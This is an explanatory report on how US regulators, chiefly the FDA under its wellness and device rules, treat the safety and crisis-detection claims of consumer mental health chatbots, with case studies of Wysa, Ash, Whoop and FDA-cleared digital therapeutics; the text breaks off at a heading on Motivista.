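# Regulating safety claims made by consumer mental health chatbots

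## What mental health chatbots claim about safety

A mental health chatbot is a computer program that talks with people, by text or voice, about how they feel. Some lead the user through breathing exercises or techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment that works on habits of thought. Others mostly respond to what the user says. They are cheap or free and available at any hour, which matters a lot to people who cannot find a therapist or don't want others to know they are looking for one.

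Makers of mental health chatbots advertise them as safe, and some promise that the software will detect when a user is thinking of suicide and direct that person to help. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive advertising. Several states have passed chatbot laws, and the European Union has rules for both medical devices and AI. Even so, most of these products reach the public before anyone outside the company has checked the safety claims. By November 2026, the FDA had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care, according to *AI Chatbots and Mental Health*, a briefing from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress.

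### The products

Ash, which the New York company Slingshot AI launched in July 2025, and Wysa, an app with more than 6 million users, are purpose-built mental health chatbots, designed and sold for emotional support. In Apple's App Store, Slingshot AI says it trained a specialist model for Ash on a large private set of expert data. According to Wysa's *Privacy & Terms*, the app relies on decision trees and responses that clinicians have approved, and a large language model (the kind of AI that writes fluent text on request) has a narrower role.

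ChatGPT is OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, and people use it to discuss personal problems as well as to work on spreadsheets. Replika is a companion chatbot that its maker sells as a friend or partner for ongoing conversation.

A digital therapeutic is software that treats a diagnosed condition and that regulators oversee as a medical device. One example is Rejoyn, a smartphone programme of exercises and short lessons that the FDA cleared in 2024 for adults with depression. It is not a chatbot. Woebot, a CBT chatbot that once operated in over 120 countries, sought FDA approval but shut down before getting it, according to *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026). The paper says US regulation depends on the software's purpose. The FDA strictly controls software for diagnosing and treating mental illness, while the FTC more lightly regulates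 software for the general well-being of people without a diagnosis.

Users pay little attention to these distinctions. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) has a section on people who use general-purpose chatbots as companions. Nothing stops a person with severe depression from downloading an app meant for everyday stress.

### How many people use them

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for mental health or emotional support range from one in ten to one in three, mostly because the surveys asked different people different questions. In February and March 2026, 16% of US adults told KFF, a health policy research organisation, that they had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. The survey had 1,343 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points, so the total is roughly 40 million people, give or take several million. Pew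 Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that one in ten of the 5,119 adults surveyed that February said they used chatbots for emotional support, a narrower category than information. Age makes a large difference. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives the figure for young adults in its title, and GAO reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025.

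*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. This is the most recent figure and the highest, but it excludes people who don't use AI. Among AI users with severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. The figure for severely distressed users matters more for judging promises about crises, because it suggests that the people most likely to need those promises kept are also the most likely to turn to AI for support.

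In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) combines this with a figure of about 800 million weekly users, which works out to about 1.2 million people. OpenAI's estimate depends on how well the company detects such signs.

Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 36% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, while 17% think they do more to help. About three in ten were not sure. Among adults under 30, who use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, 41% said chatbots do more to hurt and 23% said they do more to help. A company selling to such a wary audience has a good reason to display the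 word "safe" prominently.

### Four kinds of claim

Some claims are about who, or what, the user is talking to. One example is the title of Slingshot AI's *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* (2025). Ash's App Store text also promises that users will "get professional guidance". But the launch announcement includes the line "This isn't about replacing therapists", and the App Store text ends with a disclaimer that talking to Ash does not create a relationship between a patient and a medical professional. In a transcript on the FDA's website, a user asks Ash whether it can "basically act like a therapist", and the reply includes the words "I'm not a therapist!" Other products make such claims more directly. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* lists a chatbot named "Licensed trauma therapist" on Character.AI, a service that offers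 conversation with invented characters, although states give such licences to people.

A second kind of claim is about what the product achieves. On its 2026 home page, Wysa cites peer-reviewed research "showing improvements in mood and wellbeing outcomes" and reports that 91% of users find the app helpful. Slingshot AI reports that 91% of Ash users "made progress or met goals they set for themselves". According to the small print, that figure comes from a study still under way and covers only people who speak to Ash a few times a week or more, so it leaves out anyone who tried Ash twice, got nothing from it and deleted it. Neither figure shows how the same people would have fared without the app.

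Wysa has also made a more medical claim. On an undated page about its work for Britain's National Health Service, which it may since have reworded, the company credits the app alone with "clinically significant improvements in moderate symptoms of depression and anxiety". Yet its 2026 home page carries the disclaimer that Wysa "cannot and will not offer medical or clinical advice". Cooper and colleagues, who interviewed 24 experts, compare some products to over-the-counter drugs, which guarantee a particular relief to people with a particular complaint, and others to nutritional supplements, which guarantee almost nothing. Makers have an obvious interest in advertising the benefits of a drug while using disclaimers to promise no more than a supplement does. GAO also found two companies advertising an FDA designation that speeds up review but does not guarantee authorization.

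General safety claims are the vaguest. On its 2026 home page, Wysa offers "safe, clinically backed support", calls its app "the safe, evidence-based alternative" to the AI that people are already turning to, and includes a panel headed "Safer by design". Wysa is more careful in its terms. It describes the outputs as "designed to be clinically safe", which is a claim about the designers' intent that a bad output would not disprove. It also warns that the AI "might misunderstand and give wrong inferences" and that the technology's risks "may not be fully understood". Wysa declines to guarantee that the advice users get by messaging a human coach will be "100% safe".

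Crisis-handling claims state that a product recognises a user at risk of suicide, self-harm or another emergency and responds properly. Wysa claims on its undated page for the National Health Service that its AI "continuously looks for crisis indicators and redirects the user towards helplines". But the footer of its 2026 home page states that Wysa is "not designed to assist with crises". Its terms make a weaker claim, describing a system that "may detect any safety risks" and supply contact details for urgent care. For the coaching service, the terms use "will detect", even though a warning a few lines earlier states that the service is not for crises. The terms also ask users of the app's newer AI not to type "anything that could be harmful or unsafe". Wysa probably means abuse of the system, but a literal-minded user might well think this covers a message about wanting to die.

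Ash's App Store page does not include a claim that the app can handle crises. It ends with a notice that Ash is "not designed to be used in crisis" and a link to a directory of helplines. The app's licence terms, published well before the launch, also rule out emergency medical services (Slingshot AI, 2024). Higher on the App Store page, though, the company advertises that Ash is available around the clock and "can help right now".

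A maker can reasonably publish both a promise to handle crises and a disclaimer telling users not to rely on the app in an emergency, because the app should still respond sensibly if someone turns to it in one. But the promise usually sits at the top of the page and the disclaimer at the bottom. The disclaimer also leaves users to recognise that they are in a crisis and should go elsewhere, while the promise implies that the app will make that judgement for them.

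### What handling a crisis involves

Ajmani and colleagues define a mental health crisis as a moment when distress overwhelms a person's capacity to cope, often with suicidal thoughts, self-injury or trouble functioning. Intervention aims to calm the immediate distress and then keep the person safe. Doing this properly means noticing, asking, responding, escalating and following up, and a product can manage one of these steps but fail at the next.

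Detecting that a user is at risk is harder than searching for the word "suicide". Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, a May 2026 assessment by a US non-profit working with psychiatrists at Stanford, gives the example of a teenager who mentions rapid weight loss, stomach pain after eating, an obsession with a target weight and red marks on the knuckles. Each remark alone could be minor, but a clinician who hears all of them recognises bulimia, which can kill through heart complications. The chatbot therefore has to connect remarks that may be many messages apart.

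Asking about suicide means finding out how serious the danger is. Clinicians commonly use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which distinguishes a passive wish to be dead from active thoughts of suicide, then covers plans, intent, access to means and recent behaviour. They stay on the subject even if the person takes back what they said, because people in danger often do.

One established method for responding to a person at risk of suicide within a conversation is the Stanley-Brown safety planning intervention. The person writes down their warning signs, ways of coping, people to turn to and professionals to contact, and plans how to put any means of suicide out of reach. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had used AI in a crisis and interviewed 16 mental health experts. They concluded that a responsible reply leaves the user more ready to take some positive action, such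 as contacting another person, and less likely to take a harmful one. Their sample is small and self-selected, but it includes people who had been in the situation, whereas most evaluations use invented prompts.

Escalation passes the user from the chatbot to a person or an emergency service. The usual crisis protocol, meaning the fixed steps a product takes once it detects a crisis, is to show a hotline number. ChatGPT, for example, directs users who show signs of suicidal thinking to a hotline in their own country. Hotlines reduce the immediate risk for people who call them, but Ajmani and colleagues note that few people call when a number appears without any connection to what they were saying. Sonar, a service for schools in which human coaches write to students and AI only assists the coaches, goes further. When Common Sense Media's researchers simulated a crisis, Sonar's staff telephoned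 the emergency contact within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. An advertisement could describe both a number on a screen and a telephone call to a parent as "connecting you to help". Chatbots are also good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help, as Nix reported in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (2026).

Following up with a user at risk of suicide requires a record of earlier conversations. Suicidal thoughts come and go over days and weeks, and an app that starts every chat from nothing cannot tell that a user who seems cheerful on Tuesday made a safety plan on Monday. Follow-up also requires the app to remain available. Two purpose-built apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores in April 2026 without notice to their more than 3 million users.

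### The example app

Applying the various rules to one hypothetical advertisement shows what they do in practice. The advertisement is for a purpose-built mental health chatbot that its maker sells by subscription in the United States and the European Union. The chatbot runs on a large language model with no clinician involved, and its terms include the usual statement that it is not for emergencies. The advertisement reads: "24/7 emotional support that recognises a crisis and gets you help".

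The first three words describe a service and promise no result. "Recognises a crisis" is a claim about detection, but it does not specify which crises the app recognises or how many it misses. "Gets you help" is a claim about escalation. The maker may mean a hotline number, but a frightened subscriber at night could reasonably expect a person to get in touch, and the company employs nobody to do that. The following sections apply each set of rules to that sentence.

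## How wellness apps stay outside US medical device rules

Tens of thousands of apps offer to monitor or support mental health, but by November 2025 the FDA had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of them using AI. Both figures come from the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), which the agency wrote for its outside advisers. Most of the unauthorized apps are on the market legally, because Congress has excluded some software from FDA regulation and the agency has chosen to leave other software unregulated. Whether an app is regulated depends heavily on how its maker describes it.

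### The device definition and the 2016 exclusion

Under Section 201(h) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose "disease or other conditions", or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Products intended to affect the structure or a function of the body also count, unless they work mainly by chemical action, as drugs do. The definition doesn't require a device to be a physical object, so an app intended to treat depression can qualify.

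In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software from the definition of a medical device. Under section 520(o)(1)(B), software is not a device if its purpose is "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and it is "unrelated to the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, prevention, or treatment of a disease or ...". A meditation timer meets both requirements. An app that teaches breathing exercises to people with panic disorder may encourage a healthy lifestyle, but it fails the second requirement because panic disorder is a condition.

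The exclusion applies to software functions, so device law can cover some of a product's functions and not others. For example, device law could cover a chatbot's crisis detector but not its relaxation exercises.

The device definition covers the treatment of "disease", while the exclusion is only for software unrelated to a "disease or condition". An app for people grieving a parent might fall outside the exclusion because it relates to a condition, even if it doesn't treat a disease. It might still not be a device, because the FDA accepts that some software doesn't meet the definition even when the exclusion doesn't apply.

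### Intended use

The FDA's regulation on intended use, 21 CFR 801.4, refers to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. The agency can infer that intent from their statements, the product's design, and the circumstances in which they distribute it, so a maker cannot settle the matter by privately deciding that its app is not medical.

A chatbot maker's words include its App Store description and advertisements. The chatbot's design might include a daily questionnaire that scores the user for depression, and it might be distributed through psychiatric clinics. Either would be evidence of a medical purpose even if the marketing never mentioned depression. But regulators can review advertising much more easily than software, so makers word their marketing to avoid medical claims.

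### Enforcement discretion

Some software meets the definition of a medical device, but the FDA has announced that it does not currently intend to enforce the device rules against it. This is called enforcement discretion. The legal duties remain, and the agency can change its mind. Under its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), the FDA concentrates on software that could endanger a patient if it failed.

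The FDA publishes a list of software functions for which it chooses not to enforce its medical device rules. One helps people with diagnosed conditions such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder keep up their coping skills by offering a "Skill of the Day" or an audio message when they feel more anxious. Another sends educational information, reminders or encouragement to people recovering from addiction. A third uses location data to warn people in recovery when they come near a place already marked as high-risk. According to its online guide for software makers, the FDA generally takes this approach to software that helps people manage their own condition without suggesting specific treatments.

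These examples are a poor fit for a chatbot built on a large language model. Someone can read every "skill of the day" before the app goes on sale, but not the new replies that a model writes for each user, so it is hard to guarantee that none of those replies will suggest a treatment.

Woebot, the CBT chatbot that has since shut down, relied on this policy openly. *Digital Mental Health Tools and AI Therapy Chatbots*, a 2025 paper, quotes a disclaimer in which the company called the adult version a "non-prescription medical device under FDA enforcement discretion" that the FDA had not evaluated. The disclaimer also said the product was not intended to diagnose, monitor, treat or prevent any disease. If that was true, it is hard to see why the product was a device. In its product overview, the company promised "evidence-based behavioral health solutions", and a customer who read both statements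 could hardly have known the FDA's position on the app.

### The 2026 wellness guidance

The main document for wellness apps is the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which the agency issued on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2019 version. It is guidance, so it binds neither the FDA nor companies. In it, the FDA's device centre says it does not intend even to examine whether a product is a device if the product is low risk and intended only for general wellness use.

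The guidance allows two categories of wellness claim. Claims in the first concern weight, fitness, relaxation or stress, mental acuity, self-esteem, sleep or sexual function, and make no reference to disease. Claims in the second name a chronic disease or condition, but only to say that a healthy habit "may help to reduce the risk of" it or "may help living well with" it, and the link must be generally accepted in medicine. According to a table in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), software with only the first kind of claim is not a device, while software with the second kind gets enforcement discretion.

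The FDA's own examples show how a few words move a product across the line:

| Wellness claim | Claim outside the wellness policy |
|---|---|
| Manages stress | Helps treat an anxiety disorder |
| Tracks sleep, work and exercise, which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety | Helps treat an anxiety disorder |
| Boosts self-esteem | Treats an eating disorder, such as anorexia |
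| Improves concentration | Diagnoses or treats autism |
| Helps maintain a healthy weight | Treats or diagnoses obesity |

The same software could fall in either column. Wysa told a British audience that it improves symptoms of depression and anxiety, and that claim would belong in the right column if the company repeated it to American customers. Slingshot AI's description of Ash as an AI "designed for therapy" is harder to place, because therapy usually means treatment but the phrase names no disease.

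A product fails the low-risk condition if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses technology that may endanger people unless specific regulatory controls apply. The FDA's examples of risky products include tanning lamps, lasers, and a device that electrically stimulates the brain to improve memory. The agency also recommends asking whether it already regulates products of the same type. It warns that a product that meets both conditions and falls under the policy has not necessarily been shown to be safe or effective.

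Most of the changes from the 2019 guidance concern wearables. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) describes a broader view of what counts as low risk, which now includes non-invasive products that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose for wellness purposes. Honigman, another law firm, gives a more reserved assessment in *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, saying that the new text adds some flexibility but is not a wholesale revision.

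Some passages in the FDA's rules for sensors could matter for chatbots, although the agency has not explained whether they apply to a chatbot that measures nothing. A wellness product may now tell a user that seeing a health professional might help, as long as the notice names no disease, doesn't call the result abnormal and recommends no treatment. But a product does not qualify as a wellness product if its advertising, interface or functions include references to specific diseases or prompts that recommend a specific clinical action. The restriction on disease references is odd because the second category of wellness claims exists so that makers can refer to diseases. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), from a law firm that advises device makers, warns of ambiguities in the revised policy.

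The guidance doesn't specifically address AI. The Congressional Research Service pointed this out in February 2026 and noted that questions remained about generative AI products in particular. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI devices, published that August, also left open which products are devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

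### The Whoop letter

The clearest recent case of the FDA looking beyond a company's description of its product concerns blood pressure, not mental health. Whoop, which makes a wearable fitness tracker, sold a feature called Blood Pressure Insights that gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. The company argued that this was wellness software under the 2016 exclusion. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July, explains why the agency disagreed.

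The FDA considers a blood pressure estimate "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the seller says about it. The agency had previously cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices even though their labels didn't mention diagnosis. Whoop's feature also showed the reading on a coloured gauge with a target range. The FDA found that Whoop's disclaimers did not outweigh the design, and cited people who were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

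The FDA also concluded that the feature was not low risk, because its readings could be wrong. Someone with hypertension who got a falsely low reading might delay treatment and eventually have a stroke or heart attack. This harm would come from trusting a wrong reading rather than from the sensor touching the skin.

Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, lawyers who write for an FDA law blog, thought this went too far. Their post, *Blood Pressure Rising* (2025), calls the FDA's approach aggressive and notes that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy, had told a congressional committee weeks earlier that he wanted all Americans to use wearables.

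The FDA then relaxed its position on blood pressure in its January 2026 guidance. One of the guidance's examples of an acceptable wellness product is a wrist-worn device that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure, provided that the maker has validated the blood pressure values and that no claim implies medical use. Whoop changed its blood pressure feature and labelling. In its *Closeout Letter* (2026) of 17 June, the FDA told the company that it did not intend to enforce device requirements against the modified version.

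The FDA no longer treats every consumer blood pressure estimate as too risky for its wellness policy. But function still counts, because the regulation on intended use covers a product's design, and the new guidance lists both functionality and advertising as things that can disqualify a product from the policy. In its closeout letter, which covers only Whoop's modified feature, the FDA did not concede that the feature is not a device. The outcome offers chatbot makers some reassurance, but relying on a disclaimer alone would be unwise.

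### Is a suicidal crisis a "condition"?

A claim that a chatbot can handle a crisis does not clearly fit the FDA's wellness guidance. The guidance's first category covers stress and self-esteem but does not mention suicidal thoughts, and the second covers chronic diseases that healthy habits may ease. A maker who wants to stay outside device law therefore has to argue that recognising a crisis is unrelated to any disease or condition, or that the FDA should choose not to regulate the function even if it is related.

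There is a good argument that a chatbot's claim to detect suicidal intent relates to a medical condition. Suicidal thinking is a recognised symptom of depression, and software that identifies people at risk from what they type does something close to screening. Under the 2026 guidance, a product that explicitly targets screening or monitoring of a condition is not a wellness product. In its 2025 paper for advisers, the FDA defines mental health diagnostics broadly, as devices intended to contribute to the assessment, evaluation, monitoring or diagnosis of a patient. It also counts "uses that increase a patient's access to mental health professionals" among the purposes of a digital mental health device, which fairly describes escalation. If a blood pressure figure is inherently associated with hypertension, an alert for suicidal intent is surely associated with mental illness.

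The maker has some good replies. Suicidal thinking is not itself a disease, and people with no mental disorder can reach a crisis after a bereavement or bankruptcy. Showing a hotline number does not treat anything. A crisis protocol could also be a safety feature rather than the product's purpose, like a lifeguard at a swimming pool. The FDA already tolerates some software for emergencies. Its published list includes apps that let a user start a pre-specified emergency call or alert first responders, and questionnaires that recommend a type of health care facility based on a person's symptoms.

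The lifeguard comparison suits an app that quietly shows a helpline number when a user mentions suicide, but it works less well if the company advertises the feature, because advertising is evidence of intended use. Crisis detection also differs from the FDA's emergency examples. The user of an emergency call button decides that there is an emergency, and someone who fills in a symptom questionnaire has at least asked for an assessment. A crisis detector assesses people who haven't asked for it and may have opened the app to talk about something else, such as work.

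An advertised promise to recognise suicidal crisis probably relates to a condition, so the 2016 exclusion probably does not cover it. The drawback of reading the law this way is that, if every crisis feature counted as a device function, some makers would remove the feature and others would keep it but stop mentioning it.

### Can a crisis detector be low risk?

A chatbot that falls outside the exclusion could still escape enforcement if the FDA considered its function low risk and chose not to act. A literal reading of the guidance favours the maker. A chatbot is neither invasive nor implanted, and most of the FDA's examples of dangerous technology involve physical injury. The FDA also accepts some error, and does not regard an inaccurate exercise tracker as a safety risk if it is sold without disease claims. The agency has not authorized any chatbot for mental health care, so a maker can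 say that the FDA does not actively regulate products of this type.

The theory of risk in the Whoop letter fits crisis detection better than it fits blood pressure. If a detector misses a suicidal message, the app may carry on with a breathing exercise, and a user who has read that it recognises crises may conclude that they aren't in one. A suicidal person may have only hours, whereas high blood pressure usually does its damage over years. Under its 2022 software policy, the FDA focuses its oversight on functions that could endanger a patient by failing, and by that standard it is difficult to call a crisis detector low risk. The FDA also regulates software that treats depression, so the argument that it leaves this type of product alone depends on defining the type narrowly.

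The risk may depend on what users would have done without the app. If most of them would have told nobody, a detector that catches half of crises could still help. A maker could support this argument with data, but the wellness policy does not require it to.

### The example app

The example app's advertisement reads "24/7 emotional support that recognises a crisis and gets you help". "Emotional support" is not on the FDA's list of wellness claims, but it is close to stress management and does not mention a disease. On its own, that phrase would very likely keep the app outside device law.

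Advertising that an app "recognises a crisis" can make it harder to keep the app outside the device rules. The phrase names no disease, which helps the maker, and a lawyer could argue that it means any bad moment. Most readers, however, would take it to include suicide. The app's design supports that reading, because the software has to look for signs of suicidal intent to do what the advertisement promises. The terms usually say that the app is not for emergencies, but that kind of disclaimer failed to persuade the FDA in Whoop's case.

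The claim that an app "gets you help" is least likely to bring the app under device rules if it means giving a helpline number, which is close to the notices the guidance allows. Having clinicians take over the conversation would be better for users but would make the app look more like a medical service. The wellness policy thus gives the maker a reason to keep the help minimal.

If the maker reworded the sentence as "Support for stressful days, with helpline numbers in the app", it would clearly be a wellness claim. "Detects suicidal depression and alerts a clinician" would be a device claim, since it names a disease and promises to detect it and prompt clinical action. The actual sentence lies between the two. The app's crisis function is probably a device function, and the maker is counting on the FDA not to enforce its rules, although the agency has never publicly promised that for software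 of this kind. The company could still start selling the app without seeking anyone's approval first.

### What the FDA has done about chatbots

The FDA does not appear to have taken public action against any mental health chatbot. Hogan Lovells' *FDA enforcement against SeniorLife, Whoop signal new line in the sand* describes a tougher FDA stance on AI health apps, but bases this on two warning letters, one to Whoop and one to SeniorLife, whose product was a diagnostic app. A later round-up, Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026), lists no letters on device advertising from the FDA's main device evaluation office in the period it covers.

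The FDA has focused mostly on products whose makers already accept that they are devices. When its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, the chair opened by saying that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the agency's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). In September 2026, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots still did not fall under the FDA's purview. It quoted Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, who said most generative AI tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" until the agency clarified what it wanted.

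### Loophole or light touch?

Critics call this a loophole. In April 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, wrote to members of Congress asking that the FDA clarify which health AI counts as a wellness product. *AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care*, a summary of a news report on the letters, quotes the association's chief executive, John Whyte, who wants regulatory status to depend on what the technology does. Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology, accuses many developers of deliberately using wellness or companionship labels to avoid device rules in its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). GAO reports that experts also worry that claims about therapeutic techniques can mislead users into expecting care comparable to a professional's.

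An article in the libertarian magazine *Reason* (2025) makes the opposing case. It accepts that apps sold as treatments for depression should meet a higher standard, but argues that chatbots that answer questions, summarise conversations and suggest things to think about offer wellness support, which people can find therapeutic without receiving treatment in the FDA's sense. Another argument for light rules is that clearance is costly. Parks and Shick (2026) argue in *The TEMPO program and the future of digital mental health regulation* that this burden drives many AI mental health products into the unregulated consumer market. If so, stricter policing of labels might make labels vaguer without producing more evidence. As a middle course, Parks and Shick favour TEMPO, an FDA pilot that lets companies sell some devices while collecting data on them.

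Judging products purely by function is also a problem, because people discuss their mental health with almost any capable chatbot. A test that ignored the maker's statements could make ChatGPT a medical device because of what its users type. Some critics would welcome that, but it would be a far larger change than closing a loophole, and Congress chose the 2016 exclusion deliberately.

The case for light rules is strongest for promises about stress and sleep, where a useless app mostly wastes the customer's money. It is much weaker when a company chooses to advertise crisis detection, because someone's life could depend on that claim. The FDA could act on such claims without calling every chatbot a device. Its regulation on intended use already covers both a company's claims and its product's design, and the wellness policy protects only low-risk products, which gives the agency a reason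 not to apply it here. The agency could begin enforcement without a new law from Congress.

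## How the FDA authorizes digital therapeutics

A company that wants to advertise its app as a treatment for depression cannot rely on the FDA's wellness policy and must ask the agency for permission to sell a medical device. For a psychiatric app, that usually means running a controlled trial. Companies have done this for addiction, insomnia, depression, anxiety and, in 2026, schizophrenia. The trials mostly did not test whether the apps are safe for suicidal users, though people tend to assume that authorization means they are.

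### Risk classes and routes to market

The FDA puts devices into three classes according to how much regulation they need to be reasonably safe and effective. Class I devices carry the least risk. Their makers must follow general controls, which means registering with the agency, listing their products, running a quality system and reporting injuries linked to the device, but they can usually start selling without a review. Makers of Class II devices must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for one type of device at a time. Class III devices carry the highest risk.

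The FDA has three main routes through review, which it set out for its advisers in 2025. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices, and the company must prove from scratch that its product is safe and effective. The 510(k) route, named after a section of the device law, is for low- and moderate-risk devices. The company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. A De Novo request is for a low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate. If the FDA grants it, later companies can use that device as a predicate.

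The FDA "clears" a device through 510(k) and "approves" one only through premarket approval. The difference matters for advertising because, under 21 CFR 807.97, a company misbrands its device if it suggests that clearance amounts to official approval. News coverage sometimes blurs the two terms, as when pharmaphorum's *Click claims FDA okay for first-in-class schizophrenia DTx* (2026) describes a 510(k) clearance as an approval.

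General controls still apply after a product goes on sale. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall reSET Mobile App* (2021) is the public record of Pear Therapeutics' June 2021 recall of its addiction app, reSET. (Recall classes rate the seriousness of the problem and are unrelated to device classes.) The seller of a wellness app can withdraw a faulty version without telling the FDA.

Most authorized mental health devices need a prescription, because the FDA does not consider them safe without a licensed practitioner's supervision. One exception is EndeavorOTC, an over-the-counter product for adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which is included in *FDA Perspective* (Scott, 2025), a set of slides by the official who oversees psychiatric devices.

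### The special controls for behavioural therapy apps

Most of the treatment apps that Scott lists fall under 21 CFR 882.5801, which covers a "computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders". eCFR's *Neurological Therapeutic Devices* still listed this regulation in July 2026. The regulation defines these devices as Class II, prescription-only products that deliver therapy for a specific condition to supplement outpatient treatment under a clinician.

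Under the special controls listed in FindLaw's *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders*, the maker must supply clinical data that describe a validated model of behavioural therapy for the disorder and validate that model as the device implements it. The maker must also document and test the software and analyse its hazards. Labels for patients and doctors must include instructions with pictures, a list of compatible devices, and warnings that the product is neither a stand-alone therapy nor a substitute for medication. Labels for doctors must also summarise the clinical testing.

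None of these controls mentions suicide or any other crisis. Scott's slides match each control to one of three risks: treatment that doesn't work while the patient gets worse, software failure that delays access, and mistakes in using the device. The same slides later list a missed crisis as a hazard of generative AI devices, with death by suicide among the possible harms.

The regulation leaves makers to decide whether their hazard analysis covers suicidal patients. There is a reasonable case for this. The FDA wrote the regulation for software that mostly delivers prepared lessons, and someone working through a lesson on sleep habits has little opportunity to tell the app that they want to die. The patient also has a clinician, who is supposed to notice if they become suicidal.

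### Three products, one chain

The FDA cleared the depression app Rejoyn by comparing it with reSET, and the schizophrenia app Motivista by comparing it with Rejoyn.

| | reSET | Rejoyn | Motivista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Substance use disorder | Major depressive disorder | Negative symptoms of schizophrenia |
| Route | De Novo | 510(k), predicate reSET | 510(k), predicate Rejoyn |
| Course | 12 weeks, 62 lessons | 6 weeks, 18 memory exercises and 18 lessons | 16 weeks, 44 lessons and 17 goals |
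| FDA review | 16 months | 11 months | 7.5 months |

The review times run from the day the FDA received the application to the day it decided. The dates for reSET come from RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN160018*, and those for Rejoyn (FDA, 2024) and Motivista (FDA, 2026) come from the agency's own database.

### reSET

In *Pear Therapeutics gets de novo FDA clearance for reSET, a digital therapeutic*, Comstock called reSET the first software-only therapeutic the FDA had cleared with claims to improve disease outcomes. Patients use it alongside a clinic programme that rewards them for staying off drugs.

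When the FDA announced its decision on reSET in September 2017, it cited a 12-week trial with 399 patients. Some received standard treatment, and others also used a desktop version of reSET. Among patients with problems involving alcohol, cocaine, marijuana or stimulants, 40.3% of reSET users stayed abstinent, compared with 17.6% of the others. The difference is large, but the trial had no sham app, and patients knew which treatment they were getting. The reSET group also earned prizes for negative drug tests, so the difference cannot be attributed to the software alone.

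The FDA's announcement about reSET listed suicidal thoughts and attempts among the events that occurred during the research, and attributed none of them to the software. The trial measured drug use and whether patients stayed in treatment, but not whether reSET detected that a patient was suicidal.

### Rejoyn

The drug company Otsuka sells Rejoyn for adults aged 22 and over who have major depression and already take an antidepressant. Users practise remembering faces that show different emotions and take short lessons based on CBT.

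People in mental health trials often improve on a placebo, so the FDA expects a control that matches the product in everything except the therapeutic part. Otsuka's Mirai trial randomly assigned 386 people to Rejoyn or to a sham app in which they remembered shapes instead of faces and got no lessons. After six weeks, Rejoyn users had improved by an average of 9.03 points on a standard depression scale, and the sham group by 7.25 points, about four-fifths as much. A placebo effect could also account for part of the 91% figures that Wysa and Slingshot AI advertise.

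The difference of 1.78 points was not statistically significant, because the p-value was 0.0568 and Otsuka had set the threshold at 0.049 in advance. That analysis covered the 354 participants who had completed a session and had at least one later score. Otsuka's *510(k) Summary* (2023) also reports an analysis of all 386 participants, with missing scores filled in statistically, which gave a difference of 2.12 points and a p-value of 0.0211. Patients' own ratings also favored the app. The FDA cleared the app, although by week ten the difference had shrunk to about one point, which Otsuka describes as not clinically significant.

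During the six weeks of treatment, 6 of 187 people using Rejoyn and 9 of 186 using the sham reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour serious enough to meet the trial's criteria. Otsuka does not say in its summary whether the trial excluded people at high risk of suicide. According to the summary, staff contacted participants every week by telephone or remote visit, which nobody does for ordinary users of consumer apps.

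In an unusually explicit label, Otsuka tells patients and doctors that Rejoyn does not monitor symptoms or clinical status and cannot send alerts to the prescriber. Unlike reSET, Rejoyn has no portal for clinicians, which Otsuka counted among the "minor differences" between the two products.

### Motivista

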